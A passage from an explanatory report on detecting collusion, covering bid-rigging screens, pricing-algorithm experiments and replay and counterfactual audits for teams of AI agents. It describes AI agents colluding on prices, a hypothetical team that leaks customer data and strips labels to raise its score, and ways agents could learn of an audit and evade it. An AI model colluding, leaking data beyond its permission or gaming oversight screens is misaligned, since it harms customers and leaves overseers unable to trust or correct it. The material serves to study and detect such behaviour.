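| Japan, all bids | 0.136 standard deviations | Yes |
| Japan, higher bids | 0.244 standard deviations | Yes |
| Japan, lower bids | −0.045 standard deviations | No |
| Indonesia, all auctions | 0.613 log points | Yes |
| Indonesia, electronic procurement | 1.106 log points | Yes |
| Indonesia, paper procurement | 0.389 log points | No |

The difference between high and low bids in Japan supports the collusion explanation, because rings exist to raise prices. The evidence on existing suppliers is less clear, because they were more likely to be narrow winners among both high and low bids. Unlike in Ohio, there is also no court case to check the Japanese results against.

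The study estimates that at least 5% of near-tied electronic auctions in Indonesia, and at least 3% of all near-tied auctions there, were not competitive. The true figures could be much higher, because measuring backlog detects only rings that take turns. The study found no significant evidence against competition in Georgia, Mongolia, Malta or California. Firms there may compete, or their rings may divide work differently.

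Japan's national auctions offer another way to use near ties, because firms must bid again when every bid exceeds a secret reserve price. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, report that the lowest bidder stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, even when the first bids were almost equal. The second- and third-place firms swapped places about half the time. This second comparison strengthens the first by showing that small differences between the same kinds of firms usually don't last unless the contract depends on them.

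### A near-tie test for an agent

An agent's choices can be tested in a similar way if its task ranks the options. Suppose the partner site accepts one upload at a time, so C has to decide which of two waiting tables to post first. Its instructions give each table a priority score from 0 to 100, based on how many brokers have requested it and how long it has been waiting. B and another agent, D, both produce tables, and an auditor suspects that C favours B. The log contains 300 occasions on which C had to choose between them:

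| Priority of B's table | Occasions | C posted B's table first |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 points higher than D's | 180 | 171 |
| Within 2 points of D's | 40 | 29 |
| More than 2 points lower than D's | 80 | 6 |

C put B first 206 times out of 300, or 69% of the time. That shows little, because B's table had a clearly higher priority 180 times. The 40 near ties are more informative. Suppose B's table was slightly ahead in 20 of them and slightly behind in the other 20. C should then have put B first about 20 times, whether it followed its instructions or chose at random when the scores were close. It did so 29 times. Random choice would produce a result of 29 or more about 3 times in 1,000.

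The auditor should calculate the priority scores from the written instructions. If C estimates them, it could favour B by scoring B's tables higher, and the near ties would look fair.

There may also be an innocent reason, such as B finishing ten minutes before D and C posting whichever table arrived first when the scores are close. The auditor can check this with near ties between D and a third agent, E, that has no connection with C. If C posts the earlier table first in about 29 out of 40 of those, arrival order explains the result. If it does so only about half the time, C is responding to something else about B. This test applies Bajari and Ye's exchangeability condition to agents, since C should treat equally urgent tables alike whoever made them.

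Their independence condition is less useful here because almost any team built on one model would fail it, due to the shared errors that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured.

### What agents don't have in common with firms

Economists can reason backwards from a firm's bids because they have a good idea of what the firm wants. If a contractor repeatedly gives away money, they look for an explanation. An agent that passes up a higher score may be following an instruction the auditor has forgotten, misreading the score, or choosing badly, as Kimi-K2's colluding agents did. The agents' intended objective is on record, but the investigator also has to find out whether they pursue it.

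Chassang and colleagues doubt that mistakes explain the Japanese bids, partly because firms had many chances to learn from them. That argument is much weaker for an agent that starts each night with no memory of the last one, because it can repeat the same mistake many times without learning from it.

The theory of near ties is also weaker for agents. Competing firms are roughly equally likely to win a near tie because each bids without knowing the other's bid. C sees both tables before it chooses, so nothing guarantees that it will split close calls evenly. The comparison with D and E therefore matters more than the expected figure of 20.

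A company may also have too little data. The Japanese studies had thousands of auctions with a common format and a price attached to every bid. A company might have only a few dozen comparable choices before it changes a prompt or replaces a model, after which the old records may no longer describe how the agents behave. For the result to be significant at the 5% level, C would have to put B first in at least 26 of 40 near ties, or nine of ten. Adding records from other teams would enlarge the sample, but it could also hide one team's favouritism among the other teams' honest choices. Chassang and colleagues had this problem when they combined all their auctions and found very little collusion by considering only a possible small increase in bids.

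A near-tie test therefore suits routine choices that an agent makes many times a week. It would not have helped with the insurer's leak, because that happened only once. Even in procurement, as Chassang and Kawai point out, suspicious bidding alone often gives no grounds for legal action.

### When firms find out about the test

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, tested how firms suspected of collusion respond when shown the evidence. They studied construction auctions held by Japan's infrastructure ministry, which gives each proposal a quality mark, divides it by the price and awards the contract to the highest score. If firms compete, winners and losers with nearly tied scores should have bid the same price on average. In a bidding ring they often don't, because when the ring chooses a firm with low quality marks to win, firms with higher marks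 have to bid much higher prices to make sure they lose.

Of more than 4,000 firms, 1,143 failed this test or a related one that compares the scores of firms with nearly equal prices. Kawai and Nakabayashi then inspected these firms' graphs and kept the 240 firms with the clearest patterns. They divided the 240 into groups that often bid together and chose at random which groups would receive a letter. In February 2019, they sent letters to 107 firms and nothing to the other 133. Each letter explained how the test worked, showed the firm its own results and compared them with those of a paving company that the authorities had prosecuted.

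Among the firms that had failed the main test, the price gap between narrow losers and winners changed as follows:

| Firms | Before the letters | After the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Received no letter | 1.9% | 1.4% |

If the letters had made no difference, only about 5% of the possible ways of assigning them would have shown such a large relative fall. The related test showed no significant effect, so the evidence that bidding changed is fairly good but not overwhelming.

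If the firms had started competing, prices should have fallen. Instead, winning bids stayed at around 95% of the reserve price, and more of the losing bids were above the reserve price and so could not win. The ministry gives such bids the lowest quality mark, which puts their scores far from the winner's, so the test no longer counts them as near ties and leaves them out. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably continued to collude and changed their bids to conceal it.

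An earlier draft by Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) contains more evidence for this. Among the firms that had received letters, the backlogs of narrow winners and losers still showed a jump at zero after the letters went out. This suggests the firms were still taking turns, though the draft supports this point only with graphs and gives no formal test.

Passing a published screen is therefore weaker evidence of innocence once the suspected people or agents could have learned how it works. At the insurer, C could learn about the near-tie test from an audit plan in the shared folder, or its model could have encountered the method in training. B and C could then easily evade the test by having B inflate the number of broker requests for its tables, so that the tables came out clearly ahead and no longer counted as near ties.

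Evading a screen can leave other traces, however. The Japanese firms passed one test by submitting bids that could not win, and competition authorities already treat a lack of serious bidders as a warning sign. Chassang and colleagues suggest that the missing bids may also result from evasion, since rings may have spread out their bids because the authorities were looking for ties. If a ring filled the gap with closer losing bids, the losers would gain even more by undercutting the winner, and the test also measures that gain. In a companion paper, they argue that a screen that every competitive firm can pass leaves cartels worse off even when they adapt to it.

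The insurer's auditor can use the same reasoning. If near ties between B's and D's tables used to occur twice a week and stopped soon after the audit plan appeared in the folder, the auditor needs to find out why. The auditor should compare the request counts with the brokers' emails, which B cannot edit, and keep a copy of the log from before the agents could have known about the test.

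## Forcing a deviation: what pricing algorithms show

Screens rely on records of what bidders or agents have already done. An investigator who has a working copy of the agents can also force a deviation by making one agent depart from the pattern and watching how the others respond. Economists developed this test for pricing algorithms, which set a firm's prices automatically. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, point out that competition authorities could subpoena such an algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a firm's managers.

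### Why high prices are not enough

Sellers may charge high prices because they are colluding, or because they haven't noticed that they could earn more by charging less. Calvano and colleagues give an example from 2008, when Waltman and Kaymak let learning algorithms compete by choosing how much to produce. The algorithms held back output, which raised prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But the algorithms held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Without memory, an algorithm can't punish a rival for earlier behavior, so at least some of the high prices probably came from poor learning.

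The two explanations predict different results when one seller cuts its price. If the sellers are colluding in Harrington's sense, the others will punish that seller and the cut will be unprofitable, whereas the cut will be profitable if they have simply missed an opportunity.

### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 to make. If the firms competed, they would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. In each period, both firms simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what each had charged in the previous period.

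Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each price it could charge next. Each entry is an estimate of the total profit that would follow from charging price p after seeing the pair of prices s. After every period, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

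Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, α is the weight given to new experience, and δ is the value of a unit of profit in the next period relative to one now. The programs first chose prices at random, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate and had no prior information about the market.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the firms ended up with 85% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought them.

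The researchers then forced one firm to cut its price for one period, to the level that would maximize its profit in that period. The other firm responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods.

Suppose both firms are charging 1.78, one of the more common outcomes. Under the experiment's demand formula, each earns about 0.323 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1.62 earns 0.355 for one period, a gain of 0.032. Its rival then drops to about 1.54. If both firms charge that, each earns 0.250, or 0.073 less than before. That loss is more than twice the earlier gain, and prices have yet to recover. In over 95% of cases, the forced cut left the firm worse off overall.

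Other results also pointed to collusion. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted by lowering δ to 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the monopoly level to 16%. Programs without memory priced almost competitively. After a small forced price cut, both firms cut their prices further before returning to their earlier level. Calvano and colleagues argued that these further cuts would make sense as a punishment, but not as a drift back to the system's resting point.

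### Genuine and spurious collusion

Later research showed that similar programs could reach high prices without punishment. *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano et al., 2023) calls collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the programs are missing a chance to earn more.

They produced both kinds by changing how the programs experimented. In one version, the programs tried prices at random, as before. In the other, every estimate in the table started far too high, so a program kept switching prices until the estimate for each had fallen. The two firms sold an identical product that cost 1 to make and that buyers valued at 2. Without memory, the programs should have charged just over 1. Those that experimented at random settled at about 1.07, but those with inflated starting estimates settled well above cost. Giving the programs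 a memory made no difference if they gave future profits almost no weight.

Forced price cuts separated the two cases. Programs that were patient, had a memory and had experimented at random punished the cut, while programs that had reached high prices through inflated estimates did not.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how programs can get stuck in this way. In their example, two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows and the players split it equally, whether or not they both paid in. If it grows by a factor of 1.8, the payoffs are:

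| | The other invests | The other keeps its money |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Keep the money | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Keeping the money is always better, whatever the other player does. Yet Q-learning programs without memory spent much of their time investing, in a repeating cycle:

1. While both invest, each program's estimate for investing stays high.
2. Now and then a program tries keeping its money and earns $3.80. Eventually its estimate for keeping overtakes its estimate for investing, and it switches.
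3. Investing now earns the other program only $1.80, so it soon switches too. Both earn $2.00, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly.
4. Their estimates for investing have hardly changed, because they now rarely try it. Those estimates still date from when the other program was investing, so both programs go back to it.

The learning errors are correlated because each program's earnings depend on both programs' actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this correlation spontaneous coupling. The coupling disappears if the programs experiment enough, or if they update their estimates for all actions equally fast. Someone reading a log of the game might see a betrayal, a retaliation and a reconciliation, although neither program can remember the previous round.

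### A price war without a cartel

Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, built a model that rules out every usual route to collusion. Its two firms don't communicate, have no agreement, care only about current profit and can't carry out a complex strategy. Each firm's sales depend on both prices:

$$q_i=A-Bp_i+Cp_j$$

Each firm also estimates from past data how its rival's price moves with its own, using the line $p_j=a+b\,p_i$. If production costs nothing, the firm's most profitable price is then

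$$p_i=\frac{A+Ca}{2(B-Cb)}$$

Suppose A = 12, B = 2 and C = 1. If each firm believes the other's price doesn't respond to its own (b = 0), they settle at a price of 4, the competitive level. But a firm that believes its rival matches its price exactly (a = 0, b = 1) will charge 12 / 2 = 6, which is also the price a cartel would choose.

Small random shocks keep changing the firms' prices. Occasionally, they push both prices the same way for a while, and each firm begins to think the other is following it. Both then raise their prices, which seems to confirm the belief, and prices rise quickly towards 6. Once there, the prices stop moving together. The random shocks weaken the belief, and the firms undercut each other until prices are back near 4.

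The result looks like a cartel repeatedly collapsing into a price war. Cho and Williams conclude that coordinated price rises among algorithms are not evidence of collusion without further information, such as how the algorithms work. Their model doesn't show how often this happens in real markets, but it means an investigator can't treat a price war in the historical record as a substitute for a forced deviation.

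### Does the punishment deter anything?

The forced deviation had become the main evidence that the programs in the 2020 experiment had really colluded. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested that evidence directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, then switched off learning so they could calculate exactly what each program would do in any situation.

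The original result held up. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both programs returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The cut lost money in 92% of pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then ran further tests on the same programs:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and both then returned |
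| Start from every possible pair of prices | In 914 pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same final pattern |
| Replace the trained tables with random ones | Prices still returned after a forced change 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained programs, but took about 14 periods instead of 5 |
| Pair each program with a rival that cooperates until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever | 77% of programs undercut the rival within four periods |
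| Pair programs that had trained separately | The average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels |

Some of these results are more damaging than others. Reacting to a price increase is odd, but the 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues notes that some standard punishment strategies also respond to any departure from the agreed price. The return from every starting point is also ambiguous, because a strategy that punishes and then forgives would produce it too. Calvano and colleagues had already seen it in 92% of their sessions in 2020, and thought it showed that the programs could restart cooperation after any disruption.

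The random tables are harder to dismiss because prices usually returned even though the tables had learned nothing. The return by itself is therefore poor evidence of a strategy. The random tables also weaken the argument from small price cuts. A program that looks up its next price in a table needn't return smoothly, so prices can fall further before recovering even if no program is punishing another.

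The strongest evidence against deterrence is that most of the programs could have earned more by changing their prices. In the original test, the firm cuts its price once and then returns to its old strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead calculated the most profitable series of prices each program could have charged, given all of its partner's reactions. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already doing as well as they could. On average, the best series raised profit by 17.5%. The partner's reaction therefore deterred a single price cut but not a well-planned series of price changes. Prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never found the better plan.

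That plan requires complete knowledge of the partner's table, and a partner that was still learning might adapt. The gain also depends on training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until the pairs met the 2020 study's stopping rule, and the average gain was 10.4%. That is still too large for the high prices to count as fully enforced, but the partner's reaction did make the simplest deviation unprofitable.

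### What a forced deviation can still show

A forced deviation remains a good test of influence. If the investigator changes only one agent's action and another agent then behaves differently, the first agent affected the second. A shared calendar or model can't explain the difference. To show that the response is a punishment, the investigator also has to compare it with responses to other changes.

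Suppose C, at the insurer, refused B's harmless tables for a week after B had left a label on. The investigator could make a copy of B leave the label on one table and see whether a copy of C refuses its harmless tables again. As a control, the copy of B could deliver a different table an hour late but handle the label as usual. If the copy of C also refuses tables for a week after that, C probably reacts this way to anything unusual. If it refuses them only after the label stays on, C may be enforcing an arrangement about labels.

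An untrained agent can provide another comparison. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) measured how much trained pricing programs' reactions to price cuts differed from those of untrained programs. For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent to an untrained program would be a fresh copy with the same instructions but no history with the other agents.

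Pairing an agent with a new partner shows whether the behaviour belongs to that agent or depends on a particular partnership. When Calvano and colleagues gave pricing programs new partners and left learning on, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the monopoly level, but the programs regained much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Separating two agents may therefore stop a harmful pattern only temporarily.

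### Auditing a seller from its own data

Regulators may not be able to get a working copy of a seller's program. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs only the seller's own records of its prices and sales, and the probability with which its program chose each price.

The audit measures calibrated regret. For each price that the seller charged, the auditor asks how much more it would have earned by charging some other price on those same occasions, and adds up the answers:

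$$R(c)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\max_{q}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\Big[(q-c)\,x_t(q)-(p-c)\,x_t(p)\Big]$$

T is the number of rounds, c is the cost of making one unit, and x_t(p) is the amount the seller would sell in round t at price p. If a seller responds well to its market, its regret should shrink towards zero as it learns. This formula tests only whether one seller could have done better for itself, whereas Colosseum's regret formula compares a whole team's result with a reference outcome.

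Suppose a seller can charge 8 or 10. It charges 10 in 90% of rounds and tries 8 in the rest. It makes a sale 40% of the time at a price of 10 and 70% of the time at a price of 8. Whether 10 was a sensible price depends on the seller's cost:

| Cost | Average profit at 10 | Average profit at 8 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.80 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.02 |

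With a cost of 4, the seller loses 0.40 on average whenever it charges 10, so its regret is 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. With a cost of 6, charging 10 is the better choice, so the only regret comes from the rounds when the seller tried 8, and is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02.

The regulator usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so the audit uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. Suppose a seller fails if its regret is 0.08 or more. If the regulator believes the cost is between 4 and 5, the lowest possible regret is 0.09 and the seller fails. If the regulator extends the range to 6, the seller passes, because at a cost of about 5.33 both prices are equally profitable and the regret is zero. A seller whose true cost is 4 could therefore pass while charging too much.

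Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, showed that this can happen without any attempt to cheat. They gave two Q-learning programs their true costs and let them compete for a million rounds. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. For the seller with a cost of 0.1, the estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would pass if the regulator thought a cost of 0.3 was plausible. The researchers recommend investigating the market to narrow the range of plausible costs.

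### Why the audit looks at each price separately

A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one fixed price. Hartline and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how a colluding seller could pass that test. In its example, one seller can recognise buyers who place a low value on both sellers' products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, because it would lose the benefit of the discount for low-value buyers. But the seller would have earned more by keeping that discount and charging everyone else 0.60 instead of 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

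The audit also allows for innocent common causes. Two hotels may raise their prices on weekdays because each knows that business travellers are in town. Neither has regret if its weekday price suits weekday demand.

The auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. In the two-price example, the program charges 8 with 10% probability, so the audit counts each sale at that price ten times to represent the rounds when it charged 10. The 2024 version required the program to give every price some chance in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For any price the seller never tries, the auditor instead makes the unfavourable assumption that it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it does try.

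This takes a lot of data. For the two-price example, with a threshold of 0.08 and 95% confidence, the formula in the 2025 paper guarantees a reliable result after about 300 million rounds. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the researchers recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

Unlike a forced deviation, the audit also ignores how rivals might have retaliated against a price cut. It calculates what the cut would have earned if they had kept their prices the same. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of punishment therefore has high regret, but so does one stuck in a correlated learning error or one that uses a bad program. Hartline and colleagues accept this because a seller that wants profit has no good reason to use a program that doesn't find it. A regulator trying to lower prices may not need to separate these cases, but someone trying to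 find out whether agents coordinated does.

### Language models that set prices

Most of this research concerns Q-learning, which starts with no information about markets. Hartline and colleagues note that Fish and colleagues extended the research to large language models in 2024. A language model has already been trained on text about price wars, so it may not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to avoid one.

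Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with groups of three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would sell what. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

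Those messages are good evidence of influence and a shared aim. Whether the aim was unauthorised depends on whose permission counts. An owner who asked for as much profit as possible might be pleased with the result, but customers and competition authorities would not be.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny using a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it gives no prices for this version and reports no forced deviation. Identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with the same costs and similar products may also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. An investigator would first need to know how far the prices were above wholesale.

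If they were well above it, at least three explanations would remain. The agents might be keeping prices high because they expect the others to punish a cut. They might share a habit, such as adding the same percentage to the wholesale price. Or each might simply copy the prices on the board, as many shops do with their competitors. These explanations predict different results if the investigator changes the game:

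| Change | Fear of punishment | Shared habit | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the board | Prices fall or drift apart | Prices stay the same | Prices drift apart |
| Force one seller to cut its price for one round | The others cut theirs and stay low for some time | The others don't react | The others follow it down and back up |
| Replace the other sellers with ones that never change their prices | The agent learns to undercut them | The agent keeps its usual price | The agent matches them |

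When an investigator forces one agent to cut its price, the size and length of the others' response help distinguish collusion from ordinary competition. Suppose the wholesale price is 10, everyone charges 14, and customers buy from the cheapest seller. The investigator makes one agent charge 12 for a single round. If the others go to 11.99, they may just be competing for customers. But if they drop to 11 and stay there after the first agent has returned to 14, they are giving up money, since they could undercut it at 13.99. Dorner argued that a response that hurts the responder is much better evidence of collusion. It still isn't conclusive, because the agents might be making a mistake, so the investigator should also force one agent to raise its price and see whether the others react the same way.

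Copying rivals' prices can keep prices high even if nobody intends it to. In Cho and Williams's model, a firm that expects its rival to match its price exactly will choose the cartel price. If Anthropic's agents had noticed from the board that the others always matched their prices, each could have worked out for itself that a price cut would win no customers for long. Under Harrington's definition, this comes close to collusion, because each seller's response removes the others' reason to cut. But it would be hard to show that the agents had coordinated, and an order not to communicate would not stop them from matching prices.

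The investigator could also change what the board shows, and when. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, Q-learning programs without memory stopped colluding when they no longer updated their prices at the same time. Programs that could see a rival's current price still colluded without simultaneous updates, but those that saw only its average price since their own last update colluded only if most updates were simultaneous. If Anthropic's agents lowered their prices when shown only an average, this would suggest that the high prices depended on seeing and answering each other's moves quickly.

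Mixing different models would help test whether matching prices come from a shared habit. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that Q-learning programs with different learning settings had difficulty reaching an outcome where they all earned more than the competitive profit. If agents built on unrelated models still matched prices to the penny, a habit peculiar to one model would be unlikely to explain it.

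Tests on language models will be less exact than those on Q-learning programs. A language model has no table of 225 situations to check one by one, and it may respond differently to the same price cut on different runs. The investigator can't calculate the most profitable deviation, so they have to try cuts of various sizes and lengths, repeat each many times, and compare the results with runs that have no cut.

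## Replaying an episode with one thing changed

A forced price cut shows how agents respond to something new. An investigator can also rerun a past episode with one thing changed, which researchers call a replay. At the insurer, the investigator would restore the shared folder, the merged table and everything C had read as of 02:39, a minute before C posted the table. C would then continue from there with a copy of the partner site instead of the real one.

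A language model's behaviour varies between runs, so the investigator has to repeat the episode many times. Suppose C publishes the table in 150 of 200 runs, and in the other 50 leaves it alone or asks a member of staff.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe how to restore such a state for a team of agents. Their system, SymTrace, records every request an agent sends to a model or a tool, along with the answer. To replay an episode, it restarts the agents and checks each new request against the recorded one. If the two match, the agent gets the recorded answer; otherwise, the replay stops. When the agents reach the step the investigator wants to change, SymTrace makes the change and lets everything after it run live.

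Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs from three systems. Restarting the whole task reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, compared with 81% for a replay. An investigator who reran the insurer's whole night would therefore risk getting different events from the ones under investigation.

### Removing a message

In the conspiracy, A offered to supply customer files. To find out whether this affected C, the investigator replaces A's message with neutral text of about the same length, such as a note about disk space. Deleting it would leave a gap in the thread, and C might react to the gap. Here are two results the investigator might get:

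| Version | C publishes | Fall, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's message left in | 150 of 200 (75%) | – |
| Neutral text, no detectable effect | 144 of 200 (72%) | 3 points (−6 to 12) |
| Neutral text, large effect | 40 of 200 (20%) | 55 points (47 to 63) |

If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the interval is

$$(p_1-p_2)\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{200}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{200}}$$

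The interval in the first result includes zero, but it also includes a fall of 12 points, so A's message may still have had a modest effect. The investigator would need about 1,250 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70%.

The second result leaves little doubt that the message influenced C, since nothing else differed between the two versions.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) turns this comparison into a measure. It averages the second agent's behavior over everything the first agent might have done, then calculates how far the first agent's actual choice moves the second away from that average. If A sends its offer on half of all nights, its choice carries less than 0.001 bits of information about C's choice in the first result and 0.23 bits in the second. The researchers used this measure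 as a reward to train agents to influence one another, because influence is a normal part of teamwork.

However, the first result would not clear A, because by 02:39 A had already gathered the files and B had merged them. Changing the text at that point tests only whether reading it affected C's decision about a table that already existed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, call this a direct effect. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to start the replay before A's offer and let all three agents run live. Without the offer, there might be no customer table for C to publish.

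A message can also reach C by more than one route, for example through the comment thread and through a note in C's memory. If either route alone is enough, removing only one changes nothing. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) deals with a similar problem by running four versions, in which an error enters a model's memory, its next question, both or neither. The investigator could do the same with the thread and the note.

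When a harm needs two steps, undoing either one prevents it, so each agent looks fully responsible. For example, a leak might require both A's files and B's removal of the label. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles this with the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over cases where the other step is held fixed and cases where it isn't. In an artificial test with two equally necessary steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91, and an irrelevant third step almost nothing.

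### Why influence does not settle the matter

Suppose the investigator gets the large effect. A's message influenced C, so a common cause alone can't explain what happened. But in the product manager's workflow, C might also have waited for a message from A saying that the customer files were ready. Replacing that message with a note about disk space would have stopped C just as effectively. Because designed workflows and collusion both depend on messages, replacing a message doesn't distinguish between them.

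The investigator can learn a little more by replacing B with a fresh copy that has the same written instructions but no access to the comment thread. If the copy drops the label too, the instructions are enough to explain it, and responsibility probably lies with whoever wrote them. If the copy keeps the label, B's behaviour came from the thread, but the test doesn't show whether the thread contained a private arrangement or a manager's directions.

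Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another version that keeps the message but changes the sender's name. If C publishes when the offer comes from A, but not when the same words come from an unfamiliar agent, then C is responding to A in particular. Models treat identical text differently depending on its source. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared in their own earlier reasoning.

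The investigator can also compare the effect of A's message with that of C's own instructions. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in data, replays a decision unchanged, with the user's request masked, with the incoming message cleaned, and with both changes. If C still published customer data after the investigator masked its instruction to post tables, A's message would be directing it. A manager might have given A that role, though, so the investigator still has to find out what the agents were trying to achieve and whether they had permission.

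### What the agents were acting for

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice with cheese to one side. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

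$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$$

Going left gives the mouse only a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, the mouse will go left. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe got wider, so it isn't an agent.

Like the mouse, the agents an investigator is testing have to know about the change. They must also be able to adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat would not adjust if its heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. If B is a simple file converter, it will keep dropping labels whatever the investigator changes, and any purpose behind this belongs to the people who built it.

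Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use the same idea to define intention. An agent intends an outcome o of its action a if some other action a′ would be just as good for it once o was guaranteed anyway. In simplified notation, with U for what the agent values,

$$E[U\mid a]\ \le\ E[U\mid a',\ o\text{ guaranteed}]$$

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

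Suppose B and C earn 10 points for a table without a label and 2 for one with a label. If the investigator promises them 10 points either way, they no longer have a reason to drop the label. If the investigator instead tells them that the customer data is already public, including the label still lowers their score by 8 points, so they will keep dropping it. By this definition, they intended to raise their score, and exposing customers was a side effect.

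The investigator can therefore guarantee different outcomes and see which of them changes the agents' behaviour:

| Guaranteed in advance | Agents serving the manager's purpose | Agents colluding for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers can already look up policies | Stop posting | Carry on |
| Full score whatever they post | Carry on | Stop dropping the label |

Agents in a designed workflow may follow their steps without knowing the purpose, and then neither guarantee will change what they do. Agents can also have several reasons for an action. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, but who wouldn't donate for any one of these reasons alone. A test that guarantees one outcome at a time would misidentify motives like hers.

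Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. They present such cases as demonstrations and do not estimate how often the method is correct.

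### Will the agents stop or find another way?

The same reasoning suggests a test of the three explanations. A designed workflow should stop when someone with authority says so. An accident should end when the investigator removes whatever triggered it. Colluding agents should adapt to keep the outcome they want. At the insurer, the investigator could make three changes:

| Change | Designed workflow | Accident | Collusion |
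|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw approval for posting customer data | The agents stop | C stops if it recognises the data | The agents find another way |
| Give the file format a column for labels | The agents still remove the label | The leak ends | The agents still remove the label |
| Offer an approved portal where brokers log in | The agents use it | C posts as before | The agents use it only if it counts towards their score |

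The investigator should run the portal test twice, once with portal uploads counting towards the score and once without. If the agents use the portal only when it earns them points, they are probably working for the score.

The investigator should count outcomes as well as steps. Suppose that after the investigator withdraws approval, C posts the table on the partner site in only 4 of 200 runs, but A emails the same table to partners in another 90. Customer data still gets out in 94 runs. The agents have changed their method, and counting only C's posts would make them look obedient.

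However, there are several cases in which the test could give the wrong answer.

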